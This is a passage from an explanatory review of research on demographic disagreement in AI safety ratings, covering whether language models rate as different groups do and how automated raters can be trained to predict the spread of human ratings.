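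A ratio of two small numbers can make a difference look larger than it is. Even Black GenZ raters, the most cohesive group on this measure, disagree with each other about two thirds as much as people would if they rated without looking at the images.

Low agreement doesn't show that groups differ, either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also gives an alpha of 0.24 for DICES, and calls the dataset's demographic signal weak. A large set of toxicity ratings had a similar alpha, 0.27, but a strong demographic signal, especially for age.

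Another way to compare variation within and between groups is to model each person's general strictness. Saakyan and colleagues begin with this model for ratings on a scale:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

*H<sub>ij</sub>* is rater *i*'s rating of item *j*, *β<sub>0</sub>* is the overall average, *u<sub>i</sub>* is how strict the rater is in general, *v<sub>j</sub>* is how harmful people in general find the item, and *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is whatever remains. When age, gender and ethnicity are added to the model, they account for 8.9% of the variance in strictness in DIVE and an average of about 5% across eight datasets. More than nine tenths of the variation in strictness is therefore between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

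In a version of the model for yes-or-no ratings, fitted to 306 conversations from DICES-990, the variance between raters was 3.57. The variance between types of harm and between conversations totaled 1.59. So ratings depended more on the rater than on the conversation or type of harm, though the rule that one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe may exaggerate this. Adding demographics reduced the variance between raters only to 3.31.

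This method gives each person one level of strictness for all items, so it can miss differences that cancel out. A group that was stricter than average about racist images but more lenient about nudity could appear to have no effect. Groups could therefore differ more than the 5% figure suggests.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact, while features of the requests explained 27%. The researchers point out that most of the variation was between requests, which limited how much traits could explain. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings. Ethnicity, which shows the largest differences in DIVE, was not a significant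 predictor on its own. The attributes that matter seem to depend on the task. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which demographics did not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

### Some items divide groups much more

Averages can hide large differences on particular items, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation to find such items in DIVE. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether each average was above a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the group and everyone else got opposite results at least half the time.

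Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the remaining raters passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in this category. White raters passed 17 bias images that the others flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in every category, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Age made no large difference for explicit or violent images, but GenZ raters flagged more bias images.

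Rastogi and colleagues also checked whether existing safety evaluations flagged the images that their diverse raters found harmful. A majority of the policy raters considered 24% of the images unsafe. Two automatic safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34% respectively. All three methods passed 307 of the 450 bias images. The researchers compared these results with the most common score that the diverse raters gave each image, again using the higher of each person's two scores. By that standard, all three methods missed a high proportion of harmful bias images but did better on sexually explicit images. For violent images, the policy raters and LlavaGuard had fairly low miss rates, but ShieldGemma did not.

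The result for the policy raters is partly due to how the images were chosen. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images that had split the policy raters and, among equally split ones, those that a majority had passed. In the source collection, a majority of policy raters considered about 53% of the images unsafe, more than twice the share in DIVE. The policy raters were also asked to apply a policy, while the diverse raters were asked for their own judgments, so a "miss" here may not be a mistake under the policy. The classifiers played no part in choosing the images, so their misses are better evidence that they overlook bias. In DICES, experts usually saw harm where the crowd didn't, rather than the reverse, so experts are not always too lenient.

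### Beyond the US and the UK

Saakyan and colleagues reviewed 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that included both the raters' demographics and a geographic attribute, such as country of birth. In one of them, D3CODE, 4,309 raters in 21 countries rated 4,554 texts for offensiveness, with an average of about 30 ratings per text.

The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones, based mainly on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. In D3CODE, a rater's zone accounted for 5.2% of the variance in strictness, compared with 0.8% for age and gender. D3CODE did not record ethnicity, so the 0.8% may understate the role of demographics. In DIVE, the zone of a rater's birth country added nothing significant once the model included age, gender and ethnicity. This may be because ethnicity already carried much of the same information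 and because all of DIVE's raters lived in two culturally similar countries.

Saakyan and colleagues then looked for items that only one culture would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. One D3CODE comment complained with some disgust about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

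By their definition, 10.9% of the D3CODE texts and 13.9% of the DIVE images are culturally sensitive. These figures are rough. An item qualifies if there is a better than even chance that most people in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe while most people in the others wouldn't. A quadrant can have as few as three ratings. Two "unsafe" votes out of three imply a 69% chance that most people in that quadrant would consider the item unsafe, which is enough to qualify if the other quadrants clearly find it safe. Raising the threshold from an even chance to 70% lowers the overall rate to about 3%.

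### Error, scale use and real differences of view

Two groups' ratings can differ for at least three reasons. Some raters may have been careless or misunderstood the task, the groups may use the numbers on the scale differently, or they may really disagree about what is harmful.

Carelessness is the easiest to detect. Rastogi and colleagues included five images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, that every attentive rater should have marked as not at all harmful. They also flagged people for manual review if, for example, they worked very fast or gave inconsistent answers. But a sincere rater could also show some of these warning signs. One was choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times, and someone who agreed with the majority of the policy raters on every image would have chosen it about 38 times out of 50. Written comments can help reviewers in such cases, and DIVE has 5,372 of them.

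Researchers can look for misunderstandings in the patterns of a rater's labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fitted a small set of readable rules to each DICES-350 rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters consistently marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had behaved badly, even if the chatbot's reply was fine. This is an error because it contradicts the instructions. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The guidelines didn't make clear whether this was acceptable, so it makes little sense to call these raters wrong.

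The same method also revealed differences between groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. This looks like a real difference of opinion about how to handle misinformation, though a rule that fits someone's labels may not be the reason they chose them.

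Differences in how groups use the rating scale are harder to deal with. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures of how a group's scores relate to a reference judgment of what is unsafe. The first measures what share of the images a group gave each score are unsafe according to the reference judgment, and whether that share rises as the score goes from 1 to 4. The second measures whether the group gives higher scores to unsafe images than to safe ones at all.

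When measured against DIVE's policy raters, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as other groups on the second. They could tell harmful images from harmless ones, but their finer distinctions, such as between a 1 and a 3, didn't match the policy raters' verdicts. They may use the middle of the scale differently or disagree with the policy raters about which harms are worse.

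Black groups did worst on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but they did not do worst when compared with the policy raters. Careless use of the scale should hurt a group's results in both comparisons, so a real difference from the majority's view seems more likely than carelessness. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd may not perceive severity the way historically marginalized groups do. They warn that their measures cannot show why groups differ, and recommend follow-up qualitative research.

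A little algebra shows the underlying problem. Suppose a group's mean rating is the harm its members perceive, *p*, plus a habit of choosing higher or lower numbers, *h*. The gap between women and men is then

$$(p_W - p_M) + (h_W - h_M)$$

In DIVE, women's ratings for harm to self are higher by 0.23. Women may perceive more harm, or they may perceive the same harm and choose higher numbers for it. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much each contributes to the difference.

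DIVE's second question helps a little to separate perception from habit. The same people rated the same images for harm to others, and the gap was only 0.09. If people have the same habits on both questions, subtracting one gap from the other cancels the effect of habit, and the remaining 0.14 points must come from perception. By the same calculation, perception accounts for 0.23 points of the 0.43-point gap between Black and White raters. The minimum score of 0 doesn't explain why the gaps are larger for harm to self, because it should shrink them more there, where scores are lower. The rest of each gap could come from perception, habit or both.

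Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by fixing points on the scale in advance. *PluriHarms* showed every rater the same two examples, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100. This works as long as all groups see the examples the same way, which is plausible for such extreme cases but much less so for examples in the middle of the scale. Without such anchors, an LLM rater trained on a group's ratings would learn both the group's perceptions and how it uses the scale, without separating the two.

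## Do existing language models already rate as different groups do?

The evidence mostly suggests that developers can't get each group's ratings from an existing language model without special training, even though these models have learned from text by and about many kinds of people. Models that receive no information about groups tend to match White raters slightly better than Black raters. Asking a model to rate as a member of a group often makes little difference, and can move its ratings further from that group's. But some models are good at estimating what share of a broad group would object to something, which is easier than telling groups apart.

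### Raters given no group

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the ratings of 23 open-weight models with those of 971 people. The people had rated 7,210 texts on five-point scales, judging how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, or how polite work emails were. The models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow instructions, and eleven of these were versions of the base models.

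For each text, the researchers read off the model's probability for each rating and compared these probabilities with the group distribution. They used the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as five piles of earth, this is the amount of earth we must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far we move it:

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \lvert P_k - Q_k \rvert$$

*P<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and *Q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the group that chose *k* or lower. If a model puts 10% of its probability on 5 when it belongs on 4, the distance is 0.1. If that 10% belongs on 1, the distance is 0.4. The similarity score is 1 minus the distance divided by 4, its largest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the ratings, so it doesn't reflect how far the misplaced probability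 is from the correct rating.

One comment in the data was about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups have a mean of 2.5, but the similarity between their distributions is only 0.75.

Nearly every model matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap in similarity between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. These gaps are equivalent in distance to moving an extra 36% and 19% of the probability, respectively, by one point on the scale. With the three tasks combined, every model matched college-educated people best, but on offensiveness most instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less. The models matched men and women about equally well. Base models were generally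 closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

The sizes of these gaps are not reliable, because this kind of score favors groups with more raters per text. Suppose two groups have identical views, with half of each choosing 2 and half choosing 4, and a model predicts exactly that split. If many people from the first group rated the text, the model's similarity to that group is close to 1. If only one person from the second group rated it, that group's recorded distribution is all 2 or all 4, and the similarity is 0.75. The scores differ by about 0.25 even though the two groups have the same views. The error that even a perfect predictor would show because only a few people rated each item is called a noise floor.

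The texts had about six ratings each, and many had only one from a Black or Asian rater. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, so most of their original gap came from differences in the number of raters per group. The instruction-tuned models' gaps shrank too, but every one of those models still matched White raters best. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the gap in the instruction-tuned models, but not that its size is 0.047 or that base models are more biased.

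Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three prompt wordings on four datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They checked whether the model's rating exactly matched each human rating, then used regression to estimate how the rater's gender, race and education affected the chance of a match. The effects, expressed as probabilities where 0.5 means no preference for either group, ranged from 0.46 to 0.55.

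The direction also changed between datasets. The models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters about toxicity in the NLPositionality dataset. By far the best predictor of agreement between models and raters was how much people disagreed about the text. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models to label data.

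In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) also found that models' agreement with different groups often varied by dataset. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful language, with about 220,000 human ratings in total. The models' ratings correlated better with Hispanic raters' averages than with White raters' in one dataset, and worse in two others. Differences between men and women also varied. The only consistent difference was that the models were closer to White raters than to Black raters in all five datasets.

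The researchers then looked for confounders, meaning other differences between groups that affect how often a model agrees with them. For example, if Black raters received more of the contested texts, a model would agree with them less often even if it had no bias. A regression that used only gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained almost none of the variation in agreement (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means it explains nothing). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how contested each text was, how strict each rater was, how closely raters agreed with their own group, and how offensive each text was labeled.

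The gap between White and Black raters remained after accounting for these factors. The odds that a model agreed with a Black rater were about 7% lower than for a White rater in the simpler regression, and about 11% lower in the fuller one. Since the models agreed with people about 60% of the time overall, 11% lower odds is a small difference of about three percentage points in how often they agreed.

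### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when we compare results on the same data. Brown and colleagues used offensiveness and politeness ratings from a dataset called POPQUORN, as did Occhipinti and colleagues, and both found that models' ratings were closer to those of White raters. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) also used POPQUORN, with GPT-4o and Claude. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, it too found that the models' ratings were furthest from those of Black raters. The three studies therefore agree about POPQUORN, although agreement across three separate datasets would be stronger support.

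The answer also depends on how agreement is measured. On NLPositionality, Brown and colleagues counted exact matches with individual raters and found more agreement with non-White raters, while Alipour and colleagues correlated the model's ratings with each group's averages and found the highest correlation with White raters, even though the two studies had two models in common. The two measures can disagree about which group a model is closer to. If one group always rates exactly one point higher than the model, the correlation is perfect but there is never an exact match. If another group matches the model half the time and otherwise rates almost at random, it has many more exact matches but a much lower correlation.

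The studies also grouped raters differently. Brown and colleagues combined everyone who wasn't White into one category. On NLPositionality, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters and 0.41 with Black raters. Combining Asian and Black raters would hide most of the gap between Black raters and the others. The figure for Black raters is probably low partly because there were fewer of them, since averages of a few ratings are noisy and noise lowers correlations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in POPQUORN Black raters gave more ratings than Asian raters did and still had the lower correlation.

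Settling whether language models rate as different groups do takes a surprising amount of data. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 112 people who had each rated all 350 conversations in DICES-350, a chatbot-safety dataset. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe. The median person's correlation was 0.51, but averaging the ratings of three random people gave 0.72.

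To look for bias, Movva and colleagues calculated GPT-4's correlation with each of ten groups defined by race and gender, then shuffled the demographic labels thousands of times to see how much the correlations would vary by chance. All ten correlations fell within the ranges expected by chance. But a range as wide as the one for Latina women, 0.44 to 0.64, could easily include a meaningful bias, so they concluded that the dataset was too small to determine whether GPT-4 was biased. They also found that agreement with GPT-4 often varied about as much among individuals within a group as among people in general.

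The disagreements they examined by hand suggest another reason the results depend on the data. GPT-4 was more lenient than most people about chatbots giving harmless-looking medical, legal or personal advice, and stricter about positive stereotypes and weak responses to hateful remarks. A group that cares more about stereotypes would therefore look closer to GPT-4 on conversations about race than on conversations about money or health.

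The best-supported finding is that models' ratings agree slightly more with those of White raters than with those of Black raters. The evidence doesn't show that models generally rate like any one kind of person. The models studied are all weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may rate differently.

### Naming a group in the prompt

If a model doesn't represent a group by default, the easiest remedy is demographic prompting, which means naming the group in the prompt. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on DIVE, their dataset of possibly harmful images. They wrote a prompt for each of the 30 intersectional groups and compared the model's scores with that group's ratings. They also tested a version of each prompt with five example ratings added, and a baseline prompt that mentioned no group.

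The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes pairs of images and checks whether the model and the people put them in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree on the order, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. One version of the measure, which the researchers used, adjusts for ties. Here are averages for some of the broader groups:

| Prompt | Men | Women | Black raters | White raters |
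|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Group named | 0.222 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Group named, with examples | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.209 | 0.236 |

Across all groups, the correlation rose from 0.024 to about 0.23 when the prompt named the group. Adding examples made no further difference on average. That may be because the sample prompt lists only the text that users typed and a score, not the images. For instance, "A tea farmer" has a score of 3 out of 4, which is hard to interpret without the picture.

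Much of the increase from almost nothing to 0.23 could come from a difference in how the scale was explained, rather than from anything the model had learned about these groups. The model had to give a score from 0 to 4 in both cases, but only the prompts that named a group included an explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without that explanation, a small model might sometimes give high scores to safe images, which would push the correlation towards zero.

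The improvement was also about the same for each gender, generation and ethnicity, between 0.19 and 0.23. That is what we'd expect if the new prompt made the model better at rating images in general, though it is also possible that the model learned about all of these groups equally well.

One could test whether the model's scores are specific to the group named in the prompt by comparing them with a different group's ratings, such as the scores from the prompt for White GenX men with the ratings of Black GenZ women. If these correlate about as well as the matched scores and ratings do, naming the right group adds nothing. Rastogi and colleagues report no such comparison in their results or in the appendix that gives the prompts. They also don't report an even simpler test, using a prompt that explains the scale without naming a group. So their experiment can't show whether the scores reflect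 anything specific to each group.

The low correlations are also hard to interpret. Each group gave roughly one rating per image, so the model had to predict what one person thought. Even a perfect estimate of the group's average view would have a correlation well below 1. Rastogi and colleagues call the model's ability low overall, which is probably fair, but nobody knows the highest correlation it could have reached.

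Adding almost any detail to a prompt can change a model's answers. To control for this, Schäfer and colleagues compared prompts that gave a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education with "placebo" prompts that gave a height, zodiac sign, house number, favorite color and something the person enjoyed. If a zodiac sign changes the ratings as much as race does, the effect of race is little evidence that the model is responding to race in particular. They report that gender, race and age notably influenced the ratings. However, a prompt can change ratings without making them more like those of the group it describes.

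When Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate DICES conversations as a particular group would, it usually gave the same rating as it did without that instruction. When the rating did change, it didn't move closer to the group's.

### When naming a group makes the match worse

Occhipinti and colleagues measured directly whether such prompts help. They scored each model against the same group distribution twice, with and without the group in the prompt, and subtracted:

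$$\Delta s = s(\text{group named}) - s(\text{no group})$$

A positive value means that naming the group in the prompt moved the model's ratings towards that group's. Most base models improved, by 0.014 on average. The instruction-tuned models barely changed on average, but the effect differed between groups. Similarity rose slightly for White people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and fell for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest fall, 0.033, was for Black raters, so these models matched Black raters better when the prompt didn't mention their race.

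Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as moving towards majority groups and away from minority groups. The description fits race fairly well, but they count women as a minority group, and people with graduate degrees aren't obviously a disadvantaged group. The gain for people with college degrees also disappeared under another measure, which checked only whether the model's most likely rating matched the group's most common rating.

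Most of the harm occurred on the offensiveness task, where naming the group lowered similarity by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 each for Asian raters and women. Similarity fell most for Black women, by 0.087, so the more specific description did more harm. On politeness, naming a minority group did no harm.

The researchers also compared how far each prompt moved the average rating with how far the group really differed from everyone else. These are the figures for instruction-tuned models on offensiveness, with the five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

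| Group | Real difference from overall mean | Change after naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but the models raised their ratings when the prompt described a woman. For Black raters, the models shifted their ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the models exaggerate real differences and produce others that don't exist.

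The worse match for Black raters must depend partly on where the models' ratings started, because exaggeration alone doesn't explain it. A model that started at the overall mean would move from 0.052 below the Black raters' mean to 0.028 above it, which is closer. On offensiveness, instruction-tuned models tended to move up and away from the human ratings, and across models and groups, the more a prompt raised the ratings, the more similarity fell (a correlation of −0.93).

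On politeness, the models' ratings were too low without demographic prompts, averaging 0.38 against the human average of 0.58, so prompts that raised them usually helped. But only 5 of the 11 prompts moved the average in the direction in which the named group differed. Asian raters, for example, gave lower politeness ratings than other people, but the models gave higher ones when the prompt described an Asian person. The models' ratings still moved closer to those of Asian raters, because they had been too low overall. Demographic prompting can therefore improve results without any knowledge of the group, and something similar could have happened with DIVE.

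The results depend partly on the prompt's wording, but the method also failed with a different prompt. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own race or gender, the effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups. Larger models matched people in general better, but were no better at adjusting to a named group. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models could still do better.

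### Estimating a group's average

The strongest case for using existing models comes from Amin and colleagues, who asked models to estimate what percentage of women, for example, would call a comment toxic, rather than to rate the comment as a woman would. The researchers could compare these estimates with actual ratings from about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people for each of 120 comments. Other people had also guessed the percentages.

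They analyzed the errors by splitting the mean squared error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1 - \gamma)V}{k}$$

The bias, *μ*, is how far the estimates are too high or too low on average. *V* is their variance around that average, and *γ* is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Asking more people shrinks only the last term. If everyone makes similar mistakes, for example because they share a culture, the second term remains however many people you ask.

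People's own answers are unbiased but have high variance. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 1 or 0, so it misses the true share by 0.3 or 0.7, and the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to about 0.05, a typical error of 23 percentage points.

Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. For the comment in the example, that means a typical error of 20 to 26 percentage points. An estimate with that much error is still useful, because many datasets have only three to five raters per item in total and far fewer from any one group. Averaging more people's answers keeps reducing the error, but asking the same model again barely helps, because its answers hardly vary and so most of its error is bias.

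The models also estimated the percentages better than people did. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and they did worse when guessing about another gender, particularly when women guessed about men. Amin and colleagues suggest that two biases reinforce each other. Someone may picture the wrong members of the group, and may also judge the comment by their own standards. If each bias lowers the estimate by 0.1, the total squared error is 0.04, twice the sum of the squared errors from each bias alone.

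They argue that the two biases have more separate origins in a model, with one coming mainly from the original training text and the other mainly from later training and the prompt. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They compared a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model before and after its later training, which made the model much more consistent but further off on average. The variance fell from 0.033 to 0.001, while the average bias rose from 0.009 to 0.098.

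The results varied a lot between models, and some did worse than people. The prompt also affected the results. Definitions of toxicity generally helped two open-weight GPT models, but adding three example comments with the correct percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Movva and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt made models' safety ratings worse, so the lack of improvement in DIVE isn't unusual.

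Accuracy fell for smaller and more specific groups. On DICES, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested did worse on college-educated women than on college-educated people in general, and even worse on college-educated Black or Latina women. They attribute this to models having less text about such groups to learn from. Noise may explain part of the drop, since DICES has few raters from any narrow group, which makes the "correct" percentages uncertain. It doesn't explain all of it, because several models did better on GenZ men with little education than on GenZ people overall.

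### Why reasoning can make estimates worse

Amin and colleagues found that having models reason before answering was unreliable for this task and sometimes made the estimates much worse. They read some of the models' written reasoning about how non-binary people would judge the comments. The models often switched from estimating what people would say to making their own judgment of whether the comment met the definition of toxic, which the researchers call "criterion drift".

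For example, one comment called men trash. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reasoned that the comment was aimed at men and so did not target non-binary people. It estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, but 89% did. The model's reasoning is a sensible way to work out whom the comment attacks, but a poor way to predict how people react to a hostile remark.

In the cases the researchers examined, reasoning lowered the models' estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on the estimate a model gave without reasoning. On average, non-binary people considered the comments toxic 63% of the time. Without reasoning, a smaller Qwen model estimated 79%, so lowering its estimate made it more accurate. The larger Qwen model estimated 61% and GPT-5.4 nano 59%, both already too low, so reasoning made them less accurate.

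Reasoning before rating can raise or lower a model's agreement with people, so developers have to test its effect for each model and task. When Movva and colleagues asked models to analyze each conversation before rating its safety, GPT-4's correlation with the average person rose from 0.56 to 0.61, but a large Llama model's fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

### Telling groups apart

A model can estimate every group's average well without distinguishing between the groups. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men find a comment toxic, and a model estimates 66% for both. It is off by only 4 points for women and 6 for men, but it predicts no difference between them when the real difference is 10 points.

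This can happen because most of what determines a group's average is common to all groups. Nearly everyone finds a violent threat more toxic than a polite compliment. We can write the share of group *g* that finds comment *x* toxic as

$$f(x, g) = c(x) + d(x, g)$$

where *c* is the average across groups and *d* is how far this group departs from it. When *d* is usually small, a model that estimates *c* well will have a low error for every group, even if it knows nothing about *d*. Subtracting one group's share from another's removes *c* and leaves only the differences.

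Amin and colleagues used this subtraction to test 19 models and the people who had guessed the percentages. For each comment, they calculated the real and predicted differences between two groups. They then correlated the two across all comments, so an estimator that gives both groups the same number gets no credit.

People guessing about their own gender had a correlation of 0.27. The best model, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, reached 0.34, but the difference was not statistically significant. People guessing about the other gender had the highest correlation, 0.35, even though they had been less accurate about the percentages themselves, which illustrates that the two skills are separate.

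Human guesses of the differences between men's and non-binary people's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual differences. Several models did significantly worse, including a DeepSeek model at 0.05, a Qwen model at 0.07 and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning at 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human result. Neither people nor models could predict differences between women and non-binary people, probably because the two groups mostly agreed.

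The evidence for the human advantage is only moderate. The p-values for those three models were between 0.02 and 0.03, which is weaker evidence when 19 models are being compared. The real differences are also uncertain, because with about 15 non-binary raters per comment, the recorded share can easily be off by 12 percentage points. People were better than most models at telling these two groups apart, but their correlation of 0.31 was still not high.

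Movva and colleagues had found the same contrast within a single model. GPT-4 predicted the average safety rating better than most individual people did. But when they asked it whether White raters or one other group (Black, Asian or Latinx raters) had rated a conversation as more unsafe, its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

The favorable and unfavorable results are therefore compatible. A developer who wants a rough estimate of how many women would object to a comment and can afford only a few raters may do well to ask a strong model for a percentage. But an accurate estimate for each group isn't enough to find the comments on which women and men, or Black and White raters, disagree. The model in the example above would be within 6 points for both groups and still miss every disagreement between them.

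## How can a rater be trained to predict the spread of human ratings?

A rater can learn to predict the spread of human ratings if developers train it on the share of people who chose each rating instead of on the majority label. Researchers have done this by retraining a model, by correcting one of its layers, and by adjusting only its output probabilities. All three methods bring predictions much closer to the human ratings. Adjusting the outputs takes the least compute and often achieves most of the improvement. But the methods predict only one distribution per item, so they can't show which group holds which view.

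### Scoring a predicted distribution

Software compares the model's probability for each point on the scale with the share of human raters who chose that point, and calculates a number called the loss, which measures the difference. It then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many items.

The choice of scale affects the probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each scale agreed best with human scores in at least one combination.

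The most common loss is cross-entropy. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people who chose rating *k* and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for it, then

$$\text{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

When people disagree, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy above zero. Subtracting this minimum gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match:

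$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The minimum depends only on the human ratings, so the two losses train a model in the same way. For each rating, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is *p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*. If the model gives a rating a probability of 0.9 and 60% of people chose it, training lowers that rating's logit in proportion to the difference of 0.3.

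Neither loss accounts for the order of the ratings. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) gives an example with three ordered categories, where the correct answer is the lowest. Two predictions both put 25% on the lowest category, but the first puts the remaining 75% on the middle category and the second puts it on the highest. Cross-entropy is the same for both, although the first prediction is closer to the correct answer.

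The ranked probability score (RPS) fixes this by comparing cumulative probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score for one person's rating *y* is

$$\text{RPS}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big(F(k) - \mathbb{1}[y \leq k]\big)^2$$

*F(k)* is the predicted probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and the other term is 1 if the person's rating was *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. (Some papers also divide by the number of terms.)

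The five raters from the beginning answered 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. An automated rater that predicts 2 with certainty has cumulative probabilities of 0, 1, 1 and 1. This exactly matches the three people who chose 2, so the prediction's score for each of them is 0. For each of the two who chose 4, the prediction is wrong by 1 at both *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, so its score is 2. The average is (3 × 0 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 0.80.

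If the rater predicts the true shares instead, its cumulative probabilities are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Each person who chose 2 now has a score of 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and each person who chose 4 has a score of 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The average falls to 0.48. Here are the scores for some other predictions:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Average RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for 2, 40% for 4 (the true shares) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.48 |
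| 20% for every rating | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 90% for 2, 10% for 4 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 2 with certainty | infinite | infinite | 0.80 |
| 3 with certainty | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |

The true shares score best on every measure because cross-entropy and the RPS are both strictly proper scoring rules. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if predicting the true distribution, and nothing else, gives the best expected score. A rule that rewarded a rater with the average probability it gave to people's actual ratings would not be strictly proper. The true shares would score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but predicting 2 with certainty would score 0.60, so training would teach the rater to give the minority's rating no probability.

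Proper rules can still rank imperfect predictions differently. The RPS scores a flat 20% for every rating as better than the 90/10 prediction, while cross-entropy does the reverse. For a single observed rating, cross-entropy depends only on the probability predicted for that rating, which makes it what *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) calls a local rule. It is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. If one of five people chose a rating that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance, that person alone adds about 2.4 to the KL divergence.

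This causes trouble with commercial models. Bisharat and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to grade cyberbullying as mild, moderate or severe, but OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 15 most likely tokens. At least one of the three words was missing for 97% of comments. The model's logarithmic score then depended mostly on the tiny number the researchers substituted for the missing probability, so the researchers relied on other measures.

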